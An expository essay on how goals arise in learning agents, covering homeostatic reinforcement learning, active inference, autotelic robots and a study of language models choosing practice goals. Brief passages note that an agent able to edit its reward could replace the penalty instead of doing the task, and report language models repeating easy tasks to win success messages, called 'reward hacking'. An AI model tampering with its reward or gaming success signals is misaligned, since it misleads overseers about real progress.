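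*On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) adds three broad classes of task to the list of hard cases. These are tasks with several objectives, tasks sensitive to risk, and "modal" tasks, which concern what could happen as well as what does. Suppose that a pole balancer gets 1 for each step, and that its owner prefers a certain 1,000 steps to an even chance of 3,000 or none. An agent that maximises expected total reward would take the gamble, which averages 1,500 steps. Or suppose the owner wants the cart always to be able to stop within a second, even if it never does stop. An agent could behave identically on every run on two tracks, yet meet this requirement on only one of them. A better choice of state or reward will help in some of these cases, but the designer must then do much of the work that the hypothesis seemed to make unnecessary. A survey of the field, also called *Reinforcement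 Learning* (2024), concludes that the truth of the hypothesis depends on what "goals and purposes" means.

### Who decides what counts as reward

*Five Properties of Specific Curiosity You Didn't Know Curious Machines Should Have* (2022) notes that "goal" in this field can mean either maximising total reward or a particular accomplishment, such as grasping a spoon. The pole balancer forms goals of the second sort, at least in a weak sense. It learns to avoid regions from which the pole often falls because the critic has given them low values, although nobody programmed it to avoid them and their immediate reward is 0. These are derived goals, like the rudder angle that follows from a ship's course, and further experience can change them.

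The learner cannot revise its reward through experience. Selfridge and colleagues showed how much its behaviour depends on that reward by adding a penalty, a tenth of the penalty for failure, whenever the pole came within one degree of vertical. Near vertical is the natural place to balance a pole, and the learner had been spending 22 per cent of its time there. With the penalty, it spent 8 per cent. When they raised the penalty, it spent still less, but it also failed more often, because the penalty for hitting the end of the track was now smaller by comparison. The reward determined how the learner weighed failing against balancing near vertical, whether or not its designers would have chosen that weighting on reflection.

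Vedaie, Dalal and colleagues (2024), in *Framework for Learning and Control in the Classical and Quantum Domains*, point out that Sutton and Barto's textbook calls the reward "your way of communicating to the agent what you want achieved". They take "your" to refer to a third party besides the agent and its environment, the person who created the problem. The usual diagram shows the reward coming from the environment and leaves this person out. In the 1983 pole balancer, the rule that a fall counts as −1 was a line in the program and not part of the pole's physics.

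The standard therefore lies in a reward signal that the designer defines and the agent cannot alter. Some later agents compute their reward from the state of their own bodies, and some trained agents pursue something other than their reward, but the pole balancer does neither. If the learner could edit the signal, it could raise its total by replacing the −1 with 0 instead of balancing the pole. Letting a thermostat set its own dial would fail for the same reason.

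## Agents with bodies to maintain: reward computed from internal needs

In the pole balancer, a line in the program set the reward for a fall to −1. A rat has no such program, so anyone who explains its behaviour by reward must also explain where the reward comes from. Psychologists have sometimes defined reward as whatever animals seek, but that makes it circular to say that animals seek things because they are rewarding. *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability* (Keramati and Gutkin, 2014) avoids this problem by computing reward from the state of the animal's body. Keramati and Gutkin first presented the theory in 2011.

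The idea is a mathematical version of drive-reduction theory, which the psychologist Clark Hull set out in 1943. Hull held that a bodily need, such as a lack of food, produces a drive, and that whatever reduces the drive is rewarding. His theory dominated the study of motivation for about two decades, until too many experiments seemed to contradict it.

### Reward as a fall in drive

Let h_1, h_2 and so on be the quantities that the body regulates, such as glucose and water, and let h*_1, h*_2 and so on be their set points. (Ashby's essential variables only had to stay within a range, whereas these have an ideal value.) The drive is a number that measures how far the whole body is from its set points:

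D = (Σ|h*_i − h_i|^n)^(1/m)

That is, take each deviation, raise it to the power n, add up the results and take the m-th root. The reward for an outcome is the drive before it minus the drive after it. With n at 4 and m at 2, one unit of food has these values:

| Food deficit | Water deficit | Drive before | Drive after | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 9 | 4 | 5 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | −1 |
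| 3 | 3 | 12.7 | 9.8 | 2.9 |

The same food gives more reward to a hungrier animal, less to one that is also thirsty, and negative reward to one that is full. The exponents produce these effects. If n equalled m, an animal with a single need would get the same reward from each unit of food, however hungry it was. If m were 1, the needs would add up, and thirst would not affect the reward from food.

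Keramati and Gutkin point to experiments that fit this pattern. A rat that must work harder for each successive reward keeps working for longer if the rewards are larger or if it is hungrier. Calcium deprivation reduces an animal's appetite for phosphorus. The formula also makes the agent avoid risk. At a deficit of 3, a guaranteed unit of food is worth 5, while an even chance of two units or none is worth 4 on average. But Keramati and Gutkin chose the range of exponents to give the formula these properties, so its agreement with the experiments is only weak evidence for it.

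### Why maximising reward minimises deviation

With a discount factor of γ, the agent's total reward is Σγ^t(D_t − D_{t+1}), where D_0 is the drive at the start and D_t the drive after t steps. The first part of it, Σγ^t·D_t, is equal to D_0 + γΣγ^t·D_{t+1}, since every term after the first contains at least one factor of γ. Subtracting the second part, Σγ^t·D_{t+1}, gives:

Σγ^t(D_t − D_{t+1}) = D_0 − (1 − γ)Σγ^t·D_{t+1}

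The agent cannot change D_0, the drive it starts with. If γ is less than 1, it can therefore increase its total reward only by reducing the discounted total of its later drives. The behaviour that collects the most reward also keeps the body closest to its set points. This is the theory's central result, and it holds for any formula for D.

Suppose an animal with a food deficit of 3 can eat one unit at each step, and compare three ways of reaching its set point:

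| Route | Food deficit at each step | Total reward, γ = 1 | Total reward, γ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eat at once | 3, 2, 1, 0 | 9 | 8.5 |
| Wait two steps, then eat | 3, 3, 3, 2, 1, 0 | 9 | 6.9 |
| Starve further, then eat | 3, 4, 5, 4, 3, 2, 1, 0 | 9 | 2.9 |

When the discount factor γ is 1, the intermediate drives cancel out, and the total reward is the first drive minus the last. The agent has no reason to prefer eating at once to nearly starving first, because when it finally eats, it recovers all the reward it lost while getting hungrier. Keramati and Gutkin conclude that animals must discount future rewards to stay stable, and offer this as an explanation of why animals discount.

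That conclusion depends on defining reward as a change in drive. If the reward at each step were instead minus the drive itself, like the −(T − 20)² that would make an agent hold a room at 20 degrees, the totals for the three routes without discounting would be −5, −23 and −71, and the agent would eat at once. So the theorem explains why an agent rewarded for reducing its drive has to discount, but not why every animal that defends its set points should discount.

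An agent also gets no reward while its drive stays the same. If death merely ends the rewards, an agent that dies once it reaches its set points gets as much total reward as one that stays there for fifty years. The theorem connects reward with stability, but something else has to ensure that stability keeps an animal alive.

### Acting before the error appears

The 2014 paper applies the theory to some findings that a thermostat-like account cannot explain. In one experiment from 1980, rats received a daily injection of alcohol, which lowers body temperature, always after a distinctive cue. Their temperature fell markedly on the first day, but the drop gradually disappeared over eight days. On the ninth day the cue came without the alcohol, and their temperature rose above normal. The rats had learned to warm themselves in advance, when they had no error to correct. Hull's theory had trouble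 explaining this, because a rat that warms itself at a normal temperature increases its drive.

Keramati and Gutkin simulated an agent that could warm itself or do nothing in response to the cue. Its reward was the discounted total of the changes in drive over the next 24 hours, so a small early deviation was worth accepting to avoid a larger one later. Across 500 simulated agents, warming became more common, the fall in temperature shrank, and the temperature rose too high when the alcohol didn't come. The simulated temperature curves have the same shape as the rats', though the paper reports no statistic for how closely they fit. The agent had a suitable warming response from the start, so the simulation explains how a rat might learn when to use such a response, but not how it gets one.

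Another experiment, from 1969, separated the taste of water from its effect on the body. Thirsty animals had learned to peck a green key for water. The green key then stopped working, and a new yellow key delivered water to the mouth in one group and through a tube into the stomach in the other. The first group switched to the yellow key, pecked it more and more, and then slowed down as their thirst went away. The second group never switched.

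To explain this, Keramati and Gutkin assume that an animal computes its reward from an estimate of how the water will affect its body, based on the water's taste and feel in the mouth. The water itself then changes the body's state. In the simulation, pecking rises as the agent learns what the yellow key does and falls as its water deficit disappears. Ordinary reinforcement learning accounts only for the rise, and a simple control loop accounts only for the fall. The second group's indifference is weaker support for the model, because the simulation assigns water in the stomach an estimated effect of zero. Animals may not be so indifferent in general. *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning* (Yoshida, Sprekeler and Gutkin, 2025) cites a 2022 study in which mice learned to prefer fluids that rehydrated them better.

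Learning of this kind could be dangerous, since an animal cannot learn that a fatal temperature is bad by trying it. In another simulation, the agent started 30 units from its set point and did not know which actions were good. At each step it moved one unit up or down. At first it moved at random, but long runs in one direction were unlikely, and each step away from the set point brought a punishment that made the agent less likely to repeat it. In a million steps it never strayed more than 40 units from the set point. When Keramati and Gutkin ran 100,000 such agents for 1,500 steps each, the largest deviation was 61. Unlike Ashby's homeostat, these agents did not have to pass a limit before they changed their behaviour. But some would still have died if the fatal limit had been at 50, and like the homeostat, they had no protection against a sudden disaster such as a cliff.

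### Two nutrients and four legs

The early simulations had a handful of states and actions. Later ones use deep learning, with a large neural network learning the policy. The review by Yoshida, Sprekeler and Gutkin lists versions that work in continuous time, from camera images and on a real robot. In *Modeling long-term nutritional behaviors using deep homeostatic reinforcement learning* (2024), Yoshida, Arikawa and colleagues trained a simulated four-legged animal with eight joints to find red and blue food. Each color supplied a different nutrient, and both nutrients ran down over time. The animal had to learn both how to walk and what to eat. Its reward was the fall in drive minus small penalties for bad posture and effort, so the reward did not come from bodily needs alone.

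Biologists have found that animals handle unbalanced food in at least three ways. Suppose an animal aims for 10 units each of two nutrients, red and blue, but its only food contains twice as much red as blue. It may stop when it is as near as possible to its target overall, with 12 units of red and 6 of blue. It may stop when its excess of red equals its shortage of blue, at about 13.3 units of red and 6.7 of blue. Or it may regulate only blue, and eat until it has 10 units of blue and 20 of red.

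The simulated animal reproduced all three patterns with the same set points and reward, but a different metabolism for each. In the second case, its body could use a surplus of one nutrient to make up for a shortage of the other, and in the third it discarded any excess red. The researchers could also move the animal from the first pattern towards the third by giving blue up to 16 times as much weight in the drive. They invented these metabolisms to produce the patterns, and counted only animals that survived the test, so the results are weak evidence of how a real locust digests its food. But they show how inferring goals from behaviour can go wrong. Someone who watched two of these animals eat different amounts might easily conclude that they had different targets, when only their bodies were different.

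### When one agent's need enters another's drive

An agent's drive can also include another agent's deviation. In *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior*, Yoshida and Man (2025) simulated two agents in a setup based on experiments in which capuchin monkeys share food through a mesh. Each agent's energy is either high or low, and high energy falls to low with probability 0.1 at each step. Only one agent, the possessor, can reach the food. It can eat the food to restore its own energy or pass it to restore its partner's. The run ends if either agent's energy stays low for ten steps in a row.

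The drive is about 0.05 when energy is high and 3 when it is low. A possessor that responds only to its own drive gains nothing by passing food. Such possessors rarely passed it, even when they could observe that their partner's energy was low. Yoshida and Man then added half of the partner's drive to the possessor's. If the possessor's energy is high and its partner's is low, passing food reduces the possessor's total drive by about 1.5. If both are low, eating reduces it by about 2.9, so the possessor should feed itself first. With this change, possessors passed food regularly and sustained both agents. Those that could also observe their partner's energy passed food more selectively, when the partner needed it.

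The same thing happened when the possessor had to carry food along a track and when both agents could move around a field. In another test, the possessor saw only an outward "expression" of its partner's energy and had to learn to read it from how its own energy produced such expressions. On the track, runs lasted around 350 steps when the possessor used this information without sharing its partner's drive, and more than 2,000 when it shared the drive. Runs still averaged about 1,600 steps when the possessor shared the drive but had never learned to read the expressions, so accurate reading cannot explain all of the improvement.

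In these experiments, the possessor did not learn to help from information about its partner's need alone. It helped only when that need also affected its own reward. Yoshida and Man set the weight of the partner's need at one half, and the possessor could not change it. With a negative weight, the same learning process would presumably have produced an agent that kept food from its partner. Helping was a new goal only in the sense that the possessor learned it from a reward that the designers had extended to include its partner's need.

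### Sweet tastes and disgusting salt

In 1950, the psychologists Fred Sheffield and Thornton Roby reported that hungry rats would learn to run to a saccharin solution. Saccharin is sweet but has no calories, so it left the rats as hungry as before. If only a fall in drive were rewarding, the rats would not have learned to run to it.

Keramati and Gutkin reply that the rats overestimate what saccharin will do, because sweet things usually contain sugar. This is plausible for the first few drinks, but a rat should be able to correct a wrong estimate. The agent in *Homeostatic Reinforcement Theory Accounts for Sodium Appetitive State- and Taste-Dependent Dopamine Responding* (Duriez, Bergerot and colleagues, 2023) adjusts its estimate after each drink by a fraction of the error. If that fraction is a tenth, a first estimate of 1 for saccharin falls to about 0.12 after 20 drinks, and the agent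 loses interest. Keramati and Gutkin cite a 2012 study which found that taste without nutrition does eventually stop being rewarding. An animal would keep working for saccharin indefinitely only if experience could not correct its estimate.

For very tasty food, they propose adding a bonus T to the reward, whatever the state of the body. If the drive equals the squared deviation from the set point, a bonus of 2 per unit of food has the same effect as raising the set point by one unit. An animal at its original set point gets −1 from eating another unit, plus the bonus of 2, so it eats one more unit and then stops. This describes overeating well, but they also concede part of the objection by adding T, since it is a reward that meets no need.

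In an experiment published in 2013, Mike Robinson and Kent Berridge repeatedly showed rats a lever just before squirting an intensely salty solution into their mouths. The rats came to avoid the lever. The experimenters then used drugs to make the rats short of salt for the first time. When the lever next appeared, the rats immediately approached and nibbled it, even though they had not yet tasted salt while short of it.

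An agent that had stored only a low value for the lever could not do this, because it would have to taste the salt again and find it rewarding before revising the value. Keramati and Gutkin also describe an agent that stores the outcome it expects from an action and computes the reward from its current needs. If the lever predicts one unit of salt, this agent computes a reward of −1 when it has enough salt and +5 when its deficit is 3, so the lever becomes attractive as soon as the deficit appears.

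This answers the objection if the rat knows innately that salty-tasting food relieves a lack of salt, since it cannot have learned this from experience. Duriez and colleagues give the taste of sodium an innate starting value because the dopamine response appears the first time a deprived rat tastes it. They tuned their model to the choices of salt-deprived rats, which drank about nine times as much sodium solution as potassium solution. The model also reproduced changes in dopamine that they hadn't used for tuning. Like inexperienced rats, it could not distinguish sodium from lithium by taste. However, it stores a value for each action, so it would probably fail Robinson and Berridge's test unless it also stored what the lever predicts.

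Some rewards may have no set point. Keramati and Gutkin say they don't know how to extend the theory to social contact or novelty, and that parents who sacrifice themselves for their young contradict it. Extending it to social contact now looks less difficult, since researchers reported a brain circuit in 2025 that seems to regulate how much social contact a mouse gets, much as other circuits regulate eating.

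### Control loops alone, or loops that train values

Some writers would keep the set points but discard reward altogether. *The Mind in the Wheel* (2025), a series of essays on the pseudonymous science blog Slime Mold Time Mold, explains the mind as a collection of control loops, or "governors", that compete to direct behaviour. The essay on learning gives the example of a mouse in an overheated cage with a red lever that warms the cage and a blue lever that cools it. The mouse tries red, which makes matters worse, and gives it a value of −1. It then tries blue, which helps, and gives it +1. The mouse keeps pressing blue until the cage is too cold and the value of blue has dropped to 0. It now needs the red lever, but pressing red has always had a bad result, so it presses nothing and stays cold.

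The mouse could learn separate values for when it is hot and when it is cold, as Keramati and Gutkin's agents do. Slime Mold Time Mold objects that the mouse would then need separate values for thousands of situations, and could not apply what it learned in one to another. On its view, the mouse should learn the effects of actions, such as that blue lowers its temperature, instead of assigning them values. Each governor can then use what the mouse has learned to "vote" for blue when the mouse is too hot or for red when it is too cold.

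Steven Byrnes, a researcher who studies how brain-like AI might be made safe, answered the series in *Re SMTM*. He agrees that control loops are important, but thinks they act on voluntary behaviour indirectly. The loops help to generate reward, the reward trains a learned sense of which thoughts and plans are good, and that sense guides what we do. Loops also control some things directly, such as shivering. The mouse can learn both that the blue lever will cool it and that relief from heat is good, so the value belongs to the expected result as much as to the lever. The same reasoning explains the salt-deprived rats, and it removes the need for thousands of separate values.

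Byrnes also mentions that he sometimes avoids drinking water now so that he won't need to urinate later. The urination loop has no error at that moment, so it is hard to see why it would vote. This is a good objection if loops act only when they have an error. But Slime Mold Time Mold also proposes that each governor runs Q-learning, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm that estimates the future consequences of an action. Such a governor could vote against drinking in advance. It would also contain what amounts to a value function, and in a later essay in the series, the fear governor assigns freezing a value of 900 "safety points".

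So the two sides disagree mainly about whether the brain combines the values it learns into one currency before it chooses. Yoshida, Sprekeler and Gutkin describe a 2023 model that lies between them, in which each need has its own learner and the learners compete to select the action. It coped better with complicated, changing environments than a single learner did. This shows that separate values can be useful, but not that brains keep them separate. It seems hard to deny Byrnes's broader claim that we know many things, such as how to spell, that belong to no particular loop.

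He raises another problem, which also affects Keramati and Gutkin. The best-studied hunger neurons respond to signals from an empty stomach, a full gut and body fat, and nothing among them looks much like a set point with a comparator. Keramati and Gutkin argue that this doesn't matter, because whenever opposing influences make a quantity settle at some value, one can define a drive that is lowest at that value. They are right about the mathematics, but the same procedure would give a compass needle a set point at north. Whether an animal has a standard for its weight or merely settles at a certain weight depends on how the neurons work.

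### Active inference and the dark room

The neuroscientist Karl Friston and others developed active inference, a theory that describes the same behaviour without using reward. The agent has a model of how hidden states of the world, such as whether a burrow contains food, produce observations, such as the feeling of being fed. The surprise of an observation is −ln p, where p is its probability, so unlikely observations have high surprise. Calculating surprise exactly would often mean considering every possible hidden state, so the agent uses free energy, which is easier to calculate and never lower than the surprise. It can reduce free energy by changing its beliefs or by acting to change what it observes.

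The agent's preferences are also probabilities. An animal that prefers to be fed has a model in which it "expects" to observe itself fed. To choose an action, it calculates the expected free energy, G, of each one and picks the lowest:

G = expected surprise, judged by the preferred observations − expected information gain

Information gain is the amount by which an observation changes the agent's beliefs about hidden states. Suppose the animal assigns a probability of 0.9 to being fed and 0.1 to being hungry, so the surprise is about 0.1 for being fed and 2.3 for being hungry. It can visit a familiar burrow, where it knows it finds food at random half the time, or a new burrow, which is equally likely to always have food or never have it.

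| Action | Chance of food | Expected surprise | Information gain | G |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visit the familiar burrow | 0.5 | 1.2 | 0 | 1.2 |
| Visit the new burrow | 0.5 | 1.2 | 0.7 | 0.5 |

Both burrows offer the same chance of a meal, but one visit to the new burrow is enough to learn whether it has food, so the animal goes there. If the familiar burrow had food nine times out of ten, its G would be about 0.3, and the animal would choose that one instead.

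The first term of G is close to Keramati and Gutkin's theory. They propose that drive is a form of surprise, so the higher the drive in a bodily state, the less likely that state is for the species. Yoshida and Man's food-sharing agents used this kind of drive, with probabilities of 0.95 for high energy and 0.05 for low. The theories differ mainly in the second term. A reward learner that plans several meals ahead may also try the new burrow, because it can come back if there is food. But if this were the animal's last meal, it could not use the information, so a reward learner would have no preference between the burrows, whereas active inference would still send the animal to the new one.

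Critics have asked why an animal that minimises surprise does not find a dark, empty room and stay there, since nothing surprising would happen. In 2012, Friston, Christopher Thornton and Andy Clark replied that surprise depends on the kind of creature in the room. An animal that expects to be fed will find the room more surprising as it gets hungrier. In the example, staying in a room that is certain to have no food gives a G of 2.3, which is worse than the G for either burrow.

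The reply works, but it gives "expects" an unusual meaning. A starving animal in a dark room may correctly predict that it will be hungry tomorrow, yet it must still "expect" to be fed in the sense that guides its actions. If it revised that second expectation from experience, then after a long famine it might give hunger a probability of 0.9. Staying in the room would then have a G of only 0.1, and the animal would starve with hardly any surprise. So the preferences have to stay fixed even when evidence changes the animal's other beliefs. Keramati and Gutkin also use fixed set points, which they suggest are products of evolution.

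## Robots and programs that set their own practice goals

Once one of Keramati and Gutkin's simulated animals reaches its set points, it has nothing left to work for. A toddler who has eaten and slept, however, may spend ten minutes trying to stand one block on another, though nobody has asked for it. Roboticists have built machines that practise in a similar way, called autotelic agents, from the Greek words for "self" and "end". *Intrinsically Motivated Goal Exploration Processes with Automatic Curriculum Learning* (Forestier, Portelas and colleagues, 2022) describes autotelic learners as generating, selecting, ordering and trying out their own learning goals.

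### One round of practice

One of their test cases is a simulated robot arm with three joints and a gripper. Two sticks lie within its reach, one with a magnet at the end and one with Velcro. Some toys lie farther off, where only the matching stick can fetch them. Each object has a goal space, meaning a set of goals of the same kind, such as all the positions where the object might end up. A round of practice goes like this:

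1. The agent picks an object, say the magnetic stick, and a random target position for it.
2. It looks through its memory for the movement that left the stick nearest to that position, changes the movement slightly at random, and carries it out.
3. It measures how far the stick ended up from the target.
4. It stores the movement together with the final positions of all the objects.
5. It compares this distance with the one it achieved on the most similar earlier goal, and updates its estimate of how fast it is improving with the stick.
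6. It picks an object again, and favours those with which it is improving.

(Random changes would blur the estimate in step 5, so the agent leaves them out in one attempt in five and measures its improvement only then.)

The target position is a reference value and the distance from it is an error, but unlike a torpedo, the arm doesn't correct its movement on the way. It does better in later attempts, when its memory holds a better movement. The goal also changes from one attempt to the next, so the agent needs a skill that works for many goals. The pole balancer's policy chose a push from the measurements alone and could serve only one purpose. A goal-conditioned policy takes the goal as a second input, so the same learner can move a toy left or right on request. The arm's memory is a simple version of such a policy, and later agents use a neural network.

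Because the agent stores where everything ended up, it can learn from failures. In Forestier and colleagues' example, a learner that tries to push an object right but pushes it left has learned how to push it left. Marcin Andrychowicz and colleagues brought this idea into reinforcement learning in 2017 as "hindsight experience replay". Suppose an agent gets a reward of 0 if a puck stops on a target 30 centimetres away and −1 if it doesn't. The untrained agent's pucks stop at 5, 12 and 20 centimetres, so every attempt scores −1 and the reward doesn't distinguish one push from another. With hindsight relabelling, the agent also stores a copy of each attempt with the goal changed to where the puck stopped. These copies score 0, and the policy learns from them which pushes reach 5, 12 and 20 centimetres. It may then generalise to 30.

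The agent uses the new label only to learn which action leads where. It still has the original record, in which the puck missed, and its next target doesn't depend on where the last puck stopped. Relabeling therefore differs from a thermostat turning its dial to match the temperature of the room, despite the resemblance.

### Choosing what to practise

The agent's criterion for choosing among goals is learning progress, the recent change in its competence. Suppose it has three regions of goals, with competence running from 0 (hopeless) to 1 (perfect), and chooses each region in proportion to its progress there:

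| Goals | Earlier competence | Present competence | Progress | Share of practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Move the hand | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 | None |
| Move a passing cat | 0 | 0 | 0 | None |
| Move the stick | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.2 | All |

The agent practices only with the stick, though it is better with its hand and worse with the cat. When its competence with the stick levels off, its progress there will also fall to 0, and it will practice something else. An order from easy to hard can emerge this way without anyone specifying it.

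A toy that the agent has not yet touched with the stick also goes from 0 to 0, like the cat in the second row, which it can never control. Forestier and colleagues therefore have the agent pick an object at random in a fifth of its choices. In this example, that would give the hand and the cat about 7 per cent of the choices each and the stick 87 per cent.

In Carver and Scheier's theory of human effort, people also monitor their rate of progress, but they compare it with an expected rate and can ease off when they are ahead of it. The arm has no expected rate, so more progress is always better, as more reward is for the pole balancer. However, the arm uses progress to choose a goal, while the pole balancer uses reward to choose a push.

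Other designs reward an agent for novelty, or for outcomes that it failed to predict. That can work well in a quiet maze, where the agent runs out of new sights in one corridor and moves on to the next. But if a screen in the maze shows random static, every picture is new and watching never makes the next one predictable, so the agent can collect reward there forever. Researchers call this the noisy TV problem. It mirrors the dark room problem that critics raised against active inference. An agent that seeks learning progress has no reason to stay in either place, because its predictions cannot improve there. They are already perfect in the dark room, and they stay poor in front of the static.

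This protection depends on how accurately the agent measures its progress. Forestier, Mollard and Oudeyer (2017), in an earlier paper with the same title, give the example of predicting a die, where the estimated progress is low but noisy. An agent that guesses three throws out of ten correctly, and then five out of ten, appears to have improved as much as the agent with the stick.

### Sticks, joysticks and toys

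Forestier and colleagues ran the simulated arm 100 times in each of several versions, partly to see whether choosing goals by progress helped. They divided the surface into a grid and counted the share of cells in which the agent had managed to leave an object. The median results, after 100,000 attempts in each run, were:

| What the agent aimed for | Magnetic stick | Magnetic toy |
|---|---|---|
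| Nothing (random movements) | 0% | 0% |
| Always the toy | 0% | 0% |
| Positions for all the objects at once | 11% | 0% |
| An object picked at random | 36% | 0% |
| The object with most progress | 61% | 3% |
| Objects in an order set by hand, easy to hard | 67% | 3% |

Agents that practised only with the toy did not learn to move it, because moving the toy takes the stick, and an agent that has not practised with its hand almost never picks the stick up. Practice with the hand moved the stick in about 1.5 per cent of attempts, and practice with the stick moved the toy in about 0.1 per cent. At that rate, 20,000 attempts with the stick would move the toy about twenty times, and the agent stores each success in its memory. Luck plays a large part at this stage. At least a quarter of the agents that followed progress had no success with the toy, while some left it in up to 60 per cent of the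 cells.

Ten of the 15 objects in the scene were beyond the agent's control, including a cat and a dog that moved at random, so an agent that picked objects at random wasted two-thirds of its choices. When Forestier and colleagues removed these ten objects, random choice did about as well as learning progress. The gap between 36 and 61 per cent in this setting therefore arose mainly because learning progress steered the agent away from goals it could not achieve, and the order in which it took up the others made little difference.

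The program's rule for altering remembered movements mattered more. The agent leaves a movement unchanged up to the moment the object began to move, so it still grasps the stick and varies only what it does next. Without this rule, agents that followed progress covered 13 per cent of the stick's grid. Agents that aimed at all the objects at once, also without the rule, covered only slightly less, 11 per cent. Forestier and colleagues credit the separate goal space for each object with a great improvement, but for the stick, at least, most of that improvement may come from the rule.

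They also used a real robot, whose arm could reach two joysticks. One joystick moved a toy robot, which could push a ball that set off lights and sounds. In the 2017 trial, which had three runs of 5,000 attempts for each method, learning progress and random choice gave similar results. In the later, larger experiment, robots that followed learning progress covered a median of 18 per cent of the grid for the useful joystick, against 11 per cent for random choice. For the ball, the figures were 1.1 and 1.0 per cent. Robots that practised only with the ball scored a median of 0, so practising with other objects gave better results even for the ball.

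### Goals made from words

The arm can choose any position of the stick as a goal, but it can't choose other kinds of goals. IMAGINE, an agent that Cédric Colas and colleagues presented in 2020, states its goals in language and can put together goals it has never heard. It acts in a simulated room with animals, plants, furniture, food and water. A simulated partner uses short phrases to describe what the agent has just done, such as picking up a plant or making an animal grow. The agent learns from these descriptions to judge whether a phrase is true of what has happened, and it uses this judgement as its reward.

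The agent can swap words between phrases to invent a goal its partner never mentions, such as growing a plant. It has learned that animals grow when it brings them food or water, so at first it brings plants either one. In this room only water makes plants grow, and agents that practised the invented goal learned to bring water. Colas and colleagues found that agents that could invent goals explored more widely and coped better with unfamiliar instructions than agents that kept to the phrases they had heard.

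The change from food to water shows that this agent holds a standard, a grown plant, separately from its way of meeting it, and can therefore discover that the way is wrong. A learner that worked like a homeostat would have stored a link from plants to food. But nobody checks the agent's standard itself. Swapping words also produces goals such as growing a lamp, and if the agent's learned judgement mistook some event for a lamp growing, the agent would practise that event while appearing to succeed.

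Language can express so many goals that an agent can't measure its progress on each one separately. *MAGELLAN* (2025) uses the language model inside the agent to learn how goals relate in meaning and estimates progress from those relationships, so no expert has to group the goals first. With these estimates, the agent mastered every goal in a large set.

Other recent systems use a language model to invent the tasks. *Is this machine playing?* (2026) describes several that then filter or improve the tasks using an explicit notion of what is interesting, rewards, or a program that can check the answers. One agent from 2025 proposes its own tasks and keeps notes in files, but its designers built task proposal into its routine as a separate stage.

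Part of the appeal of these systems is the idea that language models have absorbed a human sense of what is worth trying. Molinaro, August and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task*, using a game that 175 people had already played. On each of 144 turns, the player chose one of six potions to brew, then guessed the ingredients and their order. Players were free to spend the whole game on one easy potion. A surprise test on every recipe followed. Five language models each played a text version 50 times.

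People repeated their previous potion on 54 per cent of turns, and tended to cycle through the potions once they knew the recipes. Most of the models repeated themselves more. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Qwen3 32B also preferred two-ingredient potions to four-ingredient ones more strongly than people did. GPT-5 and Qwen3 succeeded more often than people during the game, but their scores fell in the surprise test, where people got 64 per cent right. Gemini 2.5 Pro was the exception, resembling people on several measures and scoring nearly perfectly in the test, though its runs varied less than people do. Prompting the models to reason step by step or answer like a student changed little.

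Molinaro and colleagues call the repetition "reward hacking", although nobody had offered the models a reward for making a successful potion. It may be simpler to say that these models could choose goals, but chose them to get a success message, while people were after something closer to learning. Newer models may behave differently.

In 2024, Molinaro and three colleagues had concluded from the same 175 people that "latent" learning progress, which may not yet show in results, drives their choices. For example, a potion with two ingredients has 12 possible recipes. After five wrong guesses, a player who remembers them has a 1 in 7 chance on the next guess, up from 1 in 12, but still has no successes. An agent that measured progress only by successes would give up on the potion even though its chances were improving.

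### Selected or originated?

Rolf and Asada (2014), in *Where do goals come from?*, asked how an agent that starts with no goals could acquire any. They complained that in robotics a designer specifies both the variable the robot is to control and the mechanism that picks a particular goal. They added that methods that choose practice goals automatically still can't determine which variable to control. The arm, for example, chose where to put the stick, but Forestier and colleagues had decided that its goals would be about the positions of objects, and they acknowledge that the operators for building goals are predefined. *Is this machine playing?* extends the complaint to the criterion for progress, which an engineered signal or generator still defines, so on this view autotelic agents select goals but do not originate them.

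Rolf and Asada's own answer is that goals are abstractions from reward. Let c be the situation, a the action and r the reward. They look for a way to write the reward as:

r(c, a) = −‖h(c) − f(a)‖² + e_c(c) + e_a(a)

Here h(c) is a goal the agent derives from the situation, f(a) is the outcome of its action, and the first term is the squared distance between them. Of the last two terms, one depends only on the situation and the other only on the action. If a robot gets more reward the nearer its hand is to a bright object, h can pick out the object's position and f the hand's position, even though nobody has told the robot that hands or positions matter. In one of their experiments, a reward for visually striking things led the robot to represent objects as things to reach for, and also to represent its own hand.

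They also prove that any reward can take this form, which may make the form too general. Suppose the reward is 2ca, with both numbers between −1 and 1. Since 2ca = −(c − a)² + c² + a², we can call "make a equal to c" the goal. But when c is 0.5, meeting that goal earns 0.5, while setting a to 1 earns 1. This reward has no target, only a direction in which more is better, and Rolf and Asada themselves deny that mere improvement is a goal in the narrow sense. Their method may well find sensible goals when a reward has a target, but it doesn't explain where the reward comes from.

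A defender of autotelic agents can reply that agents could learn their goal spaces too. *Unsupervised Learning of Goal Spaces for Intrinsically Motivated Goal Exploration* (2018) pursues this idea, using observations of another agent. If an agent compresses what it sees into a few numbers, it can set goals for those numbers without being told that there is a stick. But somebody still has to choose the compression rule, and compression keeps whatever varies most, so if the cat moves more than the stick, the agent may learn a goal space for the cat.

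Amir, Tiomkin and Langdon (2025), in *Goals and the Structure of Experience*, suggest that goals may shape such descriptions. They define a goal as a ranking of possible patterns of experience, and group together the patterns that rank equally. To someone who only wants to get to the park, all the routes there count as one. If she also wants coffee on the way, they split into those that pass the café and those that don't. Molinaro and Collins (2023), in *A goal-centric outlook on learning*, cite an experiment that supports this kind of influence. Monkeys judged either the colour or the movement of the same dots, and the response in their prefrontal cortex depended on the task. If goals and descriptions develop together, an agent that receives a fixed list of features has missed part of the process. But the theory takes the ranking as given and doesn't explain how an agent comes to have a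 goal.

IMAGINE is a better reply to the objection. No designer listed growing a plant as a goal for the agent to practise, and the agent had to work out how to do it. It did depend on a partner's words and on a rule for recombining them. But Molinaro and Collins review evidence that people also pick up many goals from those around them, and reuse and recombine old ones. By that standard, most human goals wouldn't count as original either. The claim that such agents never originate a goal therefore seems too strong when applied to the content of their goals.

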